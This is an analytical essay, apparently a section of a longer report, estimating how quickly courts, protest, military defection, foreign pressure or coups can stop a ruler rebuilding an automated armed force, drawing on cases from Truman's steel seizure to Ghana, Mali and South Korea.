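A court can act at any time, but only when somebody brings it a case. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the US steel industry to prevent a strike that he thought would cut off weapons production. The companies went to a judge that same night, and a district court ruled for them on April 29. The Supreme Court took the case straight away, heard it in mid-May and ruled six to three on June 2, 55 days after the seizure, that Truman had no power to seize the mills. He returned them at once, and the steelworkers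 then struck for about seven weeks.

The case is encouraging because the justices rejected a wartime argument like one a ruler might make for dropping an authorization check. But it moved quickly because the seizure was public, its victims were rich companies with lawyers ready, and nobody disputed the basic facts. A weapons contract may be classified and may have no obvious victim. A losing bidder could challenge the tender, but a citizen who feared a coup two years later might struggle to show an American judge that the contract harmed him personally. Anthropic had a clear injury when the Pentagon excluded it, but the California ruling still took six months.

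South Korea's court took four months to remove President Yoon Suk Yeol, but the National Assembly had suspended his powers long before. He declared martial law late on December 3, 2024. About two and a half hours later, the 190 of 300 Assembly members who had got into the building, some by climbing the fence, voted unanimously to end it. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. A first attempt to impeach him failed on December 7 because nearly all of his party walked out. The second passed on December 14 with 204 votes, four more than it needed.

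Impeachment immediately suspended Yoon, so he lost command of the armed forces 11 days after declaring martial law. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him on April 4, 2025, day 122. The suspension matters more for a rebuild than the removal, because a suspended president can't sign contracts or order a trial, however long the judges take. Without automatic suspension, Yoon would have stayed in command until the court ruled, four months after the declaration.

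The president's removal could also have failed inside the court, which needed six votes to remove him and had only six of its nine judges when the case arrived. One hesitant judge could have blocked it until somebody filled the vacancies. Tunisia's parties had left their whole constitutional court empty, and luck partly explains the difference between the two countries.

None of this would have happened if the soldiers at the Assembly had emptied the chamber before the vote. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him to have the doors broken down and the lawmakers dragged out. Kwak did not pass on the order. Another officer, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had held back reinforcements on their way to the building. Their troops entered the building and some scuffled with staff, but they moved slowly enough for the legislators to finish voting.

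Yoon's bodyguards showed most clearly how much a court depends on people to enforce its orders. After a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, about two hundred guards and soldiers blocked the investigators at his residence on January 3, 2025, who left after about five hours. When the investigators returned with far more police on January 15, most of the guards stood aside, although some of their superiors wanted them to resist. A guard made of unchecked machines would have blocked the investigators both times.

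El Salvador's Supreme Court was faster than either of these. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele took armed soldiers into the legislature to press for a loan, and gave the members a week to approve it. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, report that the court ruled against him a few days later and he withdrew the threat. But Bukele's party won the next legislative election, its legislators replaced the judges in May 2021, and the new judges let him run for a second term that the constitution had forbidden. A court that stopped a rebuild in its first month might not stop another attempt in month 16, because the ruler's allies could have replaced its judges by then.

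Judges have no troops to enforce their rulings, so in practice compliance depends on the ruler himself or on officials who obey the court instead of him. Clerks who refuse to pay an illegal invoice matter as much here as colonels who refuse an illegal order. Forethought worries about automating both the civil service and the military, because civil servants now refuse or slow down plainly unlawful orders, and AI systems that replace them may not.

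### Protest

The main evidence on protest comes from NAVCO, a dataset begun by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth that covers resistance campaigns. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to the result. By that measure, 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average and violent ones about nine.

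The three-year average is longer than most of the rebuild times estimated earlier, but it is a poor guide to any one case. A few decade-long campaigns raise it, and the count can include long stretches of little activity. Protests that bring down a ruler often do so within weeks of drawing large crowds. The campaigns in NAVCO also have much larger aims than stopping a contract, and a government under pressure might give up a drone factory long before it would leave office.

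Chenoweth's 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* found that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns that ended after 2010 succeeded, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. The campaigns had become smaller, with average peak participation of 1.3 per cent of the population, compared with 2.7 per cent in the 1990s. Chenoweth also blamed a reliance on marches, which put less pressure on a government than strikes do, and governments that had learned how to watch and divide their opponents. The success rate of violent campaigns fell even further, so the decline does not favour armed resistance.

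To stop a rebuild, protesters would probably have to spend weeks withholding something the project needs, such as the labour of the people who make the parts. Large numbers alone are not enough. Nord and colleagues report that 7 million people joined about 2,700 rallies across the United States on October 18, 2025, against what the organisers called President Trump's authoritarian agenda. That is 2 per cent of the population, well above the recent average peak, but the protest lasted one day and the government carried on the next morning.

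People also need a reason to protest. Students in Bangladesh began marching in July 2024 over quotas for government jobs, and young people in Madagascar in September 2025 over water and power cuts. A clause missing from a weapons specification doesn't affect people's daily lives. Opponents might link it to an existing grievance, but the timing of protests would then depend on that grievance, and a ruler who keeps prices low and the electricity running may never face them.

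If the ruler ignores the protesters, they can hurt him by stopping work, which matters as long as he needs workers, or by becoming so numerous that he has to use force and finds out whether his soldiers will obey. The soldiers may obey. According to a V-Dem policy brief from January 2025, mass protests can backfire and bring more repression of opposition parties and civic groups.

### Defection

In successful uprisings, the security forces tend to give way soon after the crowds appear. In the five below, the ruler fell on the day the forces turned or within two weeks afterward.

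| Uprising | First large protest | Forces refuse or change sides | Days | Ruler out of power | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | December 16, 1989 | December 22, 1989 | 6 | December 22, 1989 | 6 |
| Egypt | January 25, 2011 | January 31, 2011 | 6 | February 11, 2011 | 17 |
| Sudan | December 19, 2018 | April 11, 2019 | 113 | April 11, 2019 | 113 |
| Bangladesh | July 1, 2024 | August 4, 2024 | 34 | August 5, 2024 | 35 |
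| Madagascar | September 25, 2025 | October 11, 2025 | 16 | October 14, 2025 | 19 |

The median is 16 days. For Egypt, the date is the day the army publicly promised not to use force against the demonstrators. For Bangladesh, it is the night the generals decided that their troops would not fire on people who broke the curfew, after police and others had killed hundreds. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina flew to India the next day.

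Defection happened in all of these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how likely it is. T has no useful value for countries like Syria and Belarus. Thousands of Syrian soldiers deserted from 2011 onward, but the core units stayed and Bashar al-Assad ruled until December 2024. In Belarus in 2020, some policemen threw away their uniforms on camera, but the force as a whole obeyed.

Soldiers usually defect when they are given an order they do not want to carry out. In *Clouds with silver linings*, a study of coups and popular protest, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) point out that orders to repress can turn the security forces against the ruler, especially when the regime already looks divided. Protest and division within the regime reinforce each other. About 13 per cent of the coups in their data happened in the same calendar year as a mass movement, and about 40 per cent happened within a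 four-year window of one.

A ruler waiting for machines can avoid giving such an order by tolerating marches and making a few concessions. The 16 days start only once a crowd is too large to ignore. If opponents need five months to gather that crowd, T is closer to five and a half months than to two weeks. This is the main reason to doubt the short time in the table.

Officers can also prepare to refuse long before the order comes. On June 1, 2020, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking US officer, walked with Donald Trump across a square near the White House that police had just cleared of protesters. Pion-Berlin and colleagues describe this as a wake-up call for the senior officers. Milley apologised publicly and over the following months kept signalling that the military should stay out of politics. When Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, he had already had seven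 months to think about where he stood. Six days later, he and the service chiefs told the forces in writing that Joe Biden would be inaugurated.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compare that episode with eight other self-coup attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. The presidents who closed the legislature and kept it closed or obedient, in Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay, all had the army's support. Of the six who failed, only Bukele in El Salvador had it. Ecuador's president tried to retire the whole supreme court in 2005, and a few weeks later Congress voted to remove him. He refused to leave until the military withdrew its support and escorted him out of the palace. Nine cases are few, but they show a clear pattern. Even a fast vote or ruling against a president who refuses to comply tends not to take effect until military leaders stop supporting him.

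Defectors may want power for themselves. In Madagascar, the colonel whose unit joined the crowd became president that same week. Dahl and Gleditsch find that a coup alongside mass mobilization tends to move a country towards democracy, while a successful coup without it tends to move a country away from democracy. If opponents rely on a few generals to stop a rebuild without mass mobilization, one of those generals may take power and complete the rebuild.

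### Foreign pressure

Sanctions, the most common form of foreign pressure, are slow. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues reviewed 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored the result and the sanctions' contribution to it from 1 to 4 each, multiplied the two scores, and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. About a third of the episodes succeeded, and a slightly smaller share of those that aimed to change a government. In an earlier edition, successful sanctions lasted about three years on average and failed ones about eight.

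The true success rate may be even lower than a third. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in that earlier edition and accepted only 5, out of 115 cases in all. In most of the others, he thought that military force had decided the outcome or that the target had never really given in. Scholars still argue about his strict standard, but on either count, three years is too long for all but the slowest rebuilds. In Venezuela, for example, Maduro was still in office almost seven years after the United States imposed sanctions on the state oil company in January 2019.

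Foreign governments might do more by slowing the rebuild than by trying to remove the ruler. A ban on exporting motors, batteries or chips to his factories would add months to R, and it could start as soon as the exporting countries agreed. The delay would help opponents at home even if the ruler did not change his mind. This is an inference, since none of the sanctions data measure the effect of such a delay. A ban would have little effect on a ruler with a large industry of his own or a friendly supplier abroad.

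Armed intervention can be quick when the target is weak. Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia lost an election on December 1, 2016, accepted the result and then rejected it on December 9. West African governments sent mediators, then moved troops to the border. Soldiers crossed it on January 19, 2017, and two days later Jammeh flew into exile, 43 days after rejecting the result. The Gambia has a small army and only one neighbour, Senegal, which led the force. Nobody would try this against China, and a ruler whose drones were almost ready would be a more dangerous target than Jammeh.

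### Guatemala in 1993

President Jorge Serrano faced a corruption investigation that might have led to his impeachment. On May 25, 1993, he dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court and suspended parts of the constitution, much as Fujimori had done in Peru a year earlier. He had the army's support, or at least its consent, on the first day.

Within hours the Constitutional Court declared Serrano's decree void. The electoral tribunal refused to organise the vote he wanted for a new assembly, and newspapers defied his censors. The United States suspended aid within days, and the Organization of American States sent a mission. Business leaders, who feared losing access to the American market, joined unions and civic groups in demanding that he go. On June 1 the army announced that it would enforce the court's ruling, and Serrano left. Four days later Congress chose the human rights ombudsman,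 Ramiro de León Carpio, to replace him.

Any one of these would probably have failed alone. The court could not have enforced its ruling by itself, and American sanctions alone might have taken their usual three years. Together they changed what officers expected one another to do. The court gave officers a lawful reason to abandon Serrano, and the aid cut and the businessmen made clear what they would lose by staying with him.

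Serrano's opponents also didn't wait for one another. Suppose a court needs 4 months, foreign governments need 3 to agree on sanctions, and officers need 1 to make up their minds. The response takes 8 months if each waits for the one before, but only 4 if all three begin on the day of discovery. If the rebuild has 6 months left, only the 4-month response finishes in time. Opponents can probably get closer to 4 months if they agree in advance who does what. But Serrano committed a single illegal act that all his opponents recognised at the same moment, which a careful ruler would avoid.

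### How often countries recover, and how soon

V-Dem's researchers study whole episodes of democratic decline instead of single crises. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of such episodes in the current worldwide wave, which began in the 1990s, later reversed. They add that elections were often the turning point and that the first electoral cycle was often decisive. Of the ten recoveries now under way, five, including those in Poland, Brazil and Guatemala, began before democracy had broken down.

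The V-Dem brief seems to contradict this. Of the 49 declines that began in democracies since 1994 and have a known outcome, 41 (84 per cent) ended in a breakdown of democracy. Both can be true, because many countries lose their democracy and regain it some years later. But even a temporary breakdown may give a ruler enough time to rebuild automated force. If a country spends three years as an autocracy before it recovers, no independent court or legislature can stop a factory during those years.

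In the brief's successful cases, decline stopped after about 4 years on average and reversed after about 6. The longest rebuild estimated earlier takes 4 years, so a ruler who started one when the decline began would, on average, have rebuilt his automated force by the time the decline stopped. Recoveries can also fail to last, as in Zambia, where voters replaced the government in 2021 but Nord and colleagues again class the country as an autocracy in 2025.

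The start and end of these episodes are imprecise, and four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call them arbitrary in many respects in a commentary printed with the 2026 report. Averages over successful cases also leave out the countries that never recovered. Recovery is a much bigger task than stopping one project, so 4 years is too long an estimate for a court that only has to cancel a contract.

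According to the brief, almost no democracy has returned to its earlier level once a decline has lasted more than ten years, with Bolivia as a possible exception. Fifteen months after the brief was published, Hungarian voters removed a government that had been in power for sixteen years, which the brief gave little reason to expect. But Poland's experience suggests that it will take years to learn whether Hungarian democracy returns to its 2010 level.

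### Who has to disobey

When a ruler complies, elections and courts can work without anyone disobeying him. Truman gave back the steel mills after losing in court, and Orbán congratulated his successor after losing an election, so no soldier had to choose whether to obey them. If a ruler refuses to comply, both depend on people who will side with the judge or the voters against their own commander. Protest also depends on such people once the ruler is willing to shoot, and defection always does, because it consists of people turning against him.

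These forms of opposition are therefore weakened most when unchecked force is ready. Defection by soldiers no longer matters if the machines can operate without them. Protesters can still put pressure on the ruler by striking, as long as the economy needs their labor. Courts and elections keep working only as long as the ruler chooses to comply, and by then he has much less reason to. Foreign armies are the exception, since they can act even if everyone inside the country obeys, though they would have to fight the machines.

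During the rebuild, the officials who must approve the use of checked weapons can refuse within minutes. But a refusal does not remove the ruler or close his factory, so opponents still need one of the forms of opposition in the table below.

The table uses rebuilding times of 2, 12 and 36 months, which fall within the short, middle and long ranges estimated earlier. Assuming the first half of each rebuild stays hidden, opponents have 1, 6 or 18 months to act. The table also assumes that the ruler does not make his legal removal impossible before they act. The German and Tunisian rulers did so within two months. Each entry is an inference from a few cases.

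| Form of opposition | Response time | Short rebuild (1 month left) | Middle rebuild (6 months left) | Long rebuild (18 months left) | If the ruler refuses to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election on a fixed date | 26 months on average for a four-year term, including the handover | Too late | About an 8% chance of being in time | About a 33% chance of being in time | Fails unless the armed forces or a foreign power act |
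| Court | About 2 to 4 months in a public emergency, 6 or more in a dispute over procurement | Too late, unless impeachment suspends the ruler within days | In time by 2 to 4 months in an emergency, with nothing to spare in a procurement dispute | In time by about a year or more | Fails unless officials and soldiers obey the court |
| Protest | 3 to 5 weeks in the fastest recent cases, about 3 years on average | In time only in the very fastest cases | In time only if it grows quickly | An average campaign is 18 months late | Can work through strikes, or if soldiers will not shoot |
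| Defection | 6 to 113 days after mass protest begins, where it happens at all | Possible if the crowds are already out | In time if protest begins within about 2 months | In time if anything sets it off | Does not need his consent, but needs people whose refusal matters |
| Foreign pressure | About 3 years for successful sanctions, 6 weeks for intervention in a weak state | Too late | Only intervention is in time | Only intervention is in time | Sanctions usually fail, and force may work against a weak state |
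| Several forms at once, as in Guatemala | 1 week after an open, illegal act | In time | In time | In time | Worked because the army changed its mind |

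## What happened when rulers built new forces of their own

Rulers have long tried to escape their dependence on the army by creating guards, militias or armed police that report only to them, sit outside the regular military's chain of command, and protect them from it. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is the closest historical parallel to rebuilding unchecked force, because the ruler depends on the old force while he creates the new one, and the old force may act first.

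### De Bruin's research on counterbalancing

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, has studied the practice most thoroughly. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) combined new data on security forces with case studies of 16 coup attempts, and she expanded the work into a book in 2020. She told Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to describe the forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She counts a force as a counterweight if it is independent of the military command and stationed within sixty miles of the capital, close enough to intercept a coup.

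She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have counterweights. But these rulers don't face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

Counterweights might defeat coups in two ways. Plotters may find it hard to coordinate with a separate force whose commanders they rarely meet, or members of that force may fight because a new military government might disband or demote them. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, the 16 coup attempts De Bruin studied, 12 of which failed, support the second explanation much more than the first.

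An example with invented numbers shows why the first months are dangerous. Suppose a ruler faces a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. His yearly risk of being overthrown is 5 per cent. He then founds a guard, which angers the army and raises the chance of an attempt to 15 per cent. Until the guard can fight, half the attempts still succeed, so his risk rises to 7.5 per cent. Once it can fight, perhaps 3 in 10 succeed, and his risk falls to 4.5 per cent.

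De Bruin's data record events by year, which is too coarse to measure how long that dangerous period lasts. A coup attempt in the year after a ruler creates a force could come a few weeks later (December to January) or nearly 24 months later (January to December of the following year). The finding is compatible with either response time.

The kind of force also matters. The Strategy Bridge reports that new popular militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police have no statistically significant effect. Creating guards or militarized police could still raise the risk, since a statistical test can miss a real effect. A small drone force stationed around a palace would most resemble a presidential guard, and one that patrolled streets would be closer to militarized police. On this evidence, a ruler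 who built either might provoke the army less than one who armed his party's supporters.

### Whether new forces cause the coups

Rulers who already fear a coup may be the ones who create new forces. De Bruin says she can't rule this out, and research reviewed in Sudduth's *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (2016) makes it plausible. Saddam Hussein, who feared a coup, created paramilitary forces and purged his officers during the war with Iran. North Vietnam's leaders, who felt safer, relaxed their control over the army.

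If threatened rulers are more likely to create new forces, that alone could produce the whole pattern, without any provocation. Suppose threatened rulers face a 20 per cent chance of an overthrow attempt each year and secure rulers face a 5 per cent chance, whether or not they create a new force. If 80 per cent of the rulers who create forces are threatened, and only 20 per cent of those who don't, the yearly chance of an attempt will average 17 per cent for rulers who create forces and 8 per cent for the rest. Creating a force would appear to double the risk even though it had no effect.

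Other researchers have measured counterbalancing differently and found different effects. Sudduth describes work by Jonathan Powell in which countries with larger paramilitary forces relative to the army had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, while the number of separate military organisations had no effect. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found that coup attempts fell and then rose as counterbalancing increased, and they found no relationship between counterbalancing and coup success. Jerg Gutmann praised De Bruin's book in a review, but his own research had left him doubtful that counterbalancing prevents coups, and he wanted to see how her results on coup success would change with other measures.

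The statistics therefore support only a cautious claim about a rebuild. Armies sometimes try to remove a ruler soon after he creates a rival force, perhaps partly because of the rivalry. Individual cases give better evidence of what the officers knew and how long they took to act.

### Ghana and Mali

De Bruin's book compares four rulers who created new forces after taking power. Officers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Modibo Keïta of Mali, while Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro of Cuba kept power. The Strategy Bridge at one point lists Mali with the more successful cases, but Keïta fell to a coup in November 1968. The times below are estimates from the general historical record, not De Bruin's measurements.

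Nkrumah's guard began as a small unit around 1960 and grew into the President's Own Guard Regiment after attempts on his life in 1962 and 1964. In 1965 he took the regiment out of the army's chain of command, and that summer he dismissed the two most senior army officers. On February 24, 1966, while he was on his way to Hanoi, army and police officers seized the capital. The guard, which had one working battalion and was forming a second, fought for several hours at his residence and then surrendered.

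The political scientist Robert Dowse writes that the plotters feared the regiment would displace regular army units in Nkrumah's favour, and that Nkrumah was building it up with Russian help. Dowse doubts that money was the plotters' main motive, because Ghana's soldiers were neither badly paid nor poorly equipped by the standards of other African countries.

Nkrumah's case raises the same doubt about cause and effect. *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing* (Mehrl and Choulis, 2021) describes how he first tried to break the hold that two ethnic groups, the Ewe and the Ga, had over the army. He blamed them for two plots to kill him and then tried to create his own forces for protection. Many officers already had reasons to remove him before the guard became a threat.

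In Mali, Keïta's party had a popular militia from the early 1960s, but he relied on it much more after the coup in Ghana alarmed him. In August 1967 he dissolved the party's leadership and gave the militia a prominent part in what he called an active revolution. Its members set up checkpoints, searched people and sometimes humiliated soldiers, so the army could see the militia's new role without intelligence reports. Junior officers led by Lieutenant Moussa Traoré took power on November 19, 1968, about 15 months later. The militia, which had several thousand members, hardly resisted.

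Officers in Ghana and Mali did not act within weeks. Ghana's took up to about a year, counting from the guard's removal from army command. That is much slower than the median of 16 days for the five uprisings in which security forces turned on a ruler once large protests had begun. Without a crowd in the streets, officers have to find one another, keep their plans secret and wait for an opportunity, such as a foreign trip. If a rebuild has only 6 months left when officers discover it, a coup as slow as Ghana's or Mali's could come too late. The officers in both countries had no deadline, though, and might have moved sooner if they had known when the new force would be ready.

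### Sierra Leone and Cuba

Stevens became prime minister in April 1968. In March 1971 the head of his army, Brigadier John Bangura, tried to overthrow him and failed. Stevens called in troops from neighbouring Guinea, who stayed for about two years. During that time he created a militarized police unit, the Internal Security Unit, with the help of Cuban trainers. The unit was a useful force by about 1974. Stevens stayed in power until he retired in 1985.

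His officers attacked before the new police force existed, and foreign soldiers then protected him while he built it. A ruler rebuilding automated force could also seek foreign protection. An ally with a few hundred reliable soldiers could keep him in office until his machines are ready, although foreign governments appear in the argument from delay mainly as possible opponents.

The failed coup also helped Stevens by giving him a reason to remove the officers he feared most. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators counterbalance their armies despite the risk of military retaliation, and draws on recent research that finds timing essential to success. For a year or two after a failed coup, a ruler may have less to fear from his army than a ruler whose army is still intact.

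Castro had an even better start, because the old army collapsed when he took power in January 1959 and his own rebels replaced it. Huber Matos, a popular rebel commander, resigned that October in protest at Communist influence, and Castro had him arrested. Days later Castro announced a national militia. By April 1961, about 18 months after its founding, the militia had roughly 200,000 members, and that month it helped defeat the exiles the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs. In June 1961 Castro created an interior ministry with its own armed forces.

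American officials had noticed what was happening, and in March 1960 President Eisenhower approved the training of exiles. The officials were concerned about Castro's whole government, not the militia in particular. The invasion did not come until 13 months later, and by then the militia could fight.

| Case | New force | Time to usable strength | Who acted, and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
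| Ghana, 1960–66 | Presidential guard | Still too weak after more than 5 years | Army and police officers, within about a year of its leaving army command | Nkrumah overthrown |
| Mali, 1960–68 | Party militia | Never able to fight the army | Junior officers, about 15 months after its role expanded | Keïta overthrown |
| Sierra Leone, 1968–74 | Militarized police | About 2 years | The army chief, before the unit existed | Stevens survived |
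| Cuba, 1959–65 | Militia, then interior ministry forces | About 18 months for the militia | Exiles backed by the United States, after 18 months | Castro survived |

The Strategy Bridge suggests that the type of force may explain the difference, since it classes both surviving rulers' forces as paramilitary police. Cuba fits this explanation poorly because it had a huge militia. The strength of the old army explains the four cases at least as well. Castro no longer had an independent army, and Stevens had Guinean soldiers to protect him from his own army. Nkrumah and Keïta each faced an army that could still defeat his new force.

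### Forces that a ruler inherits

Some rulers did not need to build a new force because they inherited a suitable one. France left gendarmeries and other paramilitary bodies in its African colonies, and the new governments used them as counterweights to the army after independence. Britain usually left a more unified professional army. Mehrl and Choulis used a global sample to test whether this difference affected later counterbalancing. In their model, Côte d'Ivoire had a 73 per cent probability of substantial counterbalancing at independence, compared with about 45 per cent if it had been a British colony.

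Côte d'Ivoire's gendarmerie was already patrolling the capital at independence in 1960 and answered directly to the president. In neighbouring Ghana, by contrast, Nkrumah had to create a guard while a strong army watched. After he was overthrown, Ghana's governments largely gave up on counterbalancing, apparently because they expected that trying to create a new force would bring another coup.

Turning an existing force to a new purpose is like changing the software in weapons already in service. It gives the army little time to react, and the ruler may not have to recruit anyone. When France created the gendarmes in Côte d'Ivoire, they were not part of any future ruler's plan. A later government could similarly repurpose unchecked weapons that an honest government bought for a foreign war.

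Mehrl and Choulis also tested whether the effect of French rule changed over time. Until the mid-1990s, France often protected friendly leaders by arming their troops and sometimes intervening, which gave those leaders less reason to counterbalance. Former French colonies relied more on counterbalancing just after independence and again once France had become less willing to intervene, so a foreign protector can evidently partly replace a guard.

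### When it pays to act early

An officer who sees a rival force growing has to decide whether to move now or wait. Let p1 be his side's chance of winning if it acts now and p2 its chance once the new force is ready. Let S be the stake, the difference between what winning and losing are worth to him, and let c be the extra cost of acting now. Acting now is worth p1 × S minus its cost, and acting later is worth p2 × S minus its cost. Acting now is therefore better if

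(p1 − p2) × S > c

Suppose officers have a 70 per cent chance of removing the ruler today and would have a 30 per cent chance after the rebuild. If success is worth 100 more to them than failure, waiting lowers their expected gain by 0.4 × 100 = 40. That is more than the extra 25 they would lose by acting now, so they are better off acting now.

Officers who act early risk more than the immediate danger. If they waited, the ruler might change his mind, lose an election or die, and they would not have to fight. Acting when part of the new force is ready may also start a war. De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. The Strategy Bridge describes her comparison of two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war.

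A ruler can change these numbers by paying the officers more. If the pay raises what they would lose by acting now from 25 to 45, they will wait. Sudduth points out that generous funding normally makes an army better able to carry out a coup later. A ruler who needs the army for only another 18 months has less reason to worry about that, but the officers may also realise that the payments will stop when the machines arrive.

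The inequality also implies that automation can discourage officers from acting even before the rebuild begins, because a smaller human army has already lost most of its power and so has less to lose by waiting. Suppose checked machines have replaced most of the soldiers, and the remaining officers have only a 30 per cent chance of removing the ruler. Even if the rebuild would reduce that chance to zero, they would lose 0.3 × 100 = 30 by waiting, barely more than they would lose by acting.

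### Acting on a suspicion

So far the officers know that the ruler is building a new force. If they only suspect it, they have to weigh the cost of waiting by the probability q that the project exists. If there is no project, their chance of success does not fall and they gain nothing by hurrying. They should act now if

q × (p1 − p2) × S > c

With the original numbers, officers should act only if q is above 25/40, or 62.5 per cent. A more powerful project lowers this threshold. If the new force would cut their later chance to 10 per cent instead of 30, waiting reduces that chance by 60 percentage points, and they should act if they are more than about 42 per cent sure. The hidden interval, H, therefore ends for officers when the evidence passes their threshold, which may happen sooner when they fear the weapons more.

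Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied a similar problem between states in *Known Unknowns* (2014), an article in *International Organization*. In their model, one state can secretly start a weapons programme that would make it stronger, and its rival has to decide whether to attack before the weapons are ready. The rival sees only imperfect signs of the programme.

Whether a state builds new weapons, and whether its rival attacks to stop it, depends on how much the weapons would change the balance of power and how easily the rival can detect the work. If the change would be small compared with the cost of war, the rival lets the programme go ahead. If it would be large and the rival would almost certainly notice, the threat of attack deters the state from starting. War becomes possible when the change would be large and detection is unreliable, because the state may take the risk and the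 rival may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of a preventive war against a country that had no such programme.

The model does not require the two sides to be states, but applying it to a ruler and his army is an inference. Suppose the ruler values a completed unchecked force at 50 and losing office at -100. He should start rebuilding only if the chance that officers discover the work and remove him is below one in three. Making the work easier to detect could therefore prevent it without a coup, which supports the argument that delay deters opportunists.

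Poor detection can also hurt an honest ruler. Suppose officers think it 80 per cent likely that their president is building an unchecked force, and such a project would leave visible signs 30 per cent of the time. If they see no signs, the probability falls only to about 74 per cent. That is still above their threshold for acting, 62.5 per cent, so they overthrow him. In about a quarter of such cases, the president would have built nothing. If a project would leave signs 90 per cent of the time, seeing none would lower the probability to about 29 per cent, and the officers would not act.

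Armies do make mistakes of this kind. Sudduth describes research by Svolik in which officers in autocracies have little reliable information about the ruler's plans, wrongly conclude that he has broken his promises to them, and try to overthrow him.

### Guards that turned on their rulers

Building a complete human guard has never made a ruler completely safe, because the guard itself may remove him. In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in his palace. Giles (2023), in *Codebook Russian Paramilitary Activity in Africa*, records that the guard also violently dispersed demonstrators. The army's leaders sided with the guard the next day, saying they wanted to avoid bloodshed. According to many reports, Bazoum had been planning to replace the guard's commander.

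Guards can also outlast the ruler who created them. Mass protests forced Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso from power in October 2014, but the powerful presidential guard he had built up remained. In September 2015, two days after a commission had recommended disbanding it, the guard detained the interim president and prime minister. Regular army units marched on the capital, the coup collapsed within about a week, and the government dissolved the guard.

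In both countries the guards had jobs and privileges to defend. De Bruin thinks these interests also lead guards to resist coups by the army, which threaten their position. The same interests can make guards fight a ruler who threatens that position himself.

A force with its own interests can even protect an election, because it can choose to side with the opposition. Mehrl and Choulis recount that after a disputed vote in Côte d'Ivoire in 2000, the gendarmerie opposed the military ruler, General Robert Guéï, and supported Laurent Gbagbo's claim to the presidency. Guéï had tried to declare himself the winner and had to flee.

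### Where machines differ

Machines have no pay, careers or regiment to defend, so they won't turn on a ruler who plans to replace them, and they won't rescue a rival who has won an election. Once an unchecked automated force is in service, it gives a ruler the protection of a human guard with much less of the risk. Someone could still take control of it, such as a commander whom the machines also obey or an engineer who can change whom they obey. But only a few people would have that access, whereas a human guard may contain hundreds who could refuse to follow its commander.

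Before the force is ready, the army may have more reason to act than Ghana's did. Nkrumah's officers feared losing favour to another regiment, but a machine force could make most officers unnecessary, so the stake, S, should be higher. Human counterbalancing often weakens a country against foreign enemies because it diverts money from the army and keeps its units from training together, which Sudduth cites as a cost that rulers have to weigh. Unchecked drones, however, could strengthen a country's defences while protecting its ruler, which would remove one reason to hesitate and make the purchase easier to justify.

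A more serious problem with the historical parallel is that most of the people who used the interval were officers staging coups. Nkrumah was overthrown without any court having ordered him to disband his guard, and Keïta lost power in a coup rather than an election. Soldiers and police then governed Ghana until 1969, and Traoré ruled Mali until another coup removed him in 1991. According to The Strategy Bridge, most successful coups against authoritarian governments replace one authoritarian with another.

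The new rulers disbanded Nkrumah's guard and Keïta's militia, and had good reason to, since men loyal to the old ruler might have tried to bring him back. Officers who captured an unfinished drone force would not have that reason to disband it, because they could change whom the drones obey, complete the order and keep the drones. When the new force was human, stopping the ruler usually also stopped the rebuild, but with drones these would be separate tasks.

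De Bruin also told Duck of Minerva that her book concerns traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States. It does not cover self-coups. In a November 2020 Hamilton College interview, *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, she said that the American military had internalized the norm of staying out of politics. That norm protects a country from generals who want power, but it also makes them unlikely to remove an elected president over a suspicious weapons contract. In an established democracy, the response would have to come mainly from civilian institutions, which are slower.

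Courts and legislators can still act on weaker evidence than officers need. Under the inequality, if waiting would mean a loss of 40 for a court's side, as it did for the officers, and holding an early hearing adds a loss of only 2, then a 5 per cent chance that the project exists justifies the hearing. Officers with the same information would need to be more than 62.5 per cent sure. Judges can also reverse a mistaken order to stop work, whereas officers can hardly restore a president they overthrew by mistake.

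## Whether a warning leads to action, and what can be agreed beforehand

A court that could stop a rebuild in 4 months is no use if nobody brings it a case. A third view, between the two opposing ones, is therefore that the delay helps only to the extent that people have prepared a response. Nobody seems to have argued this about automated weapons. Arms control specialists have discussed the same problem since 1946, because a treaty can abolish nuclear weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them.

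### Time to rebuild as a safeguard

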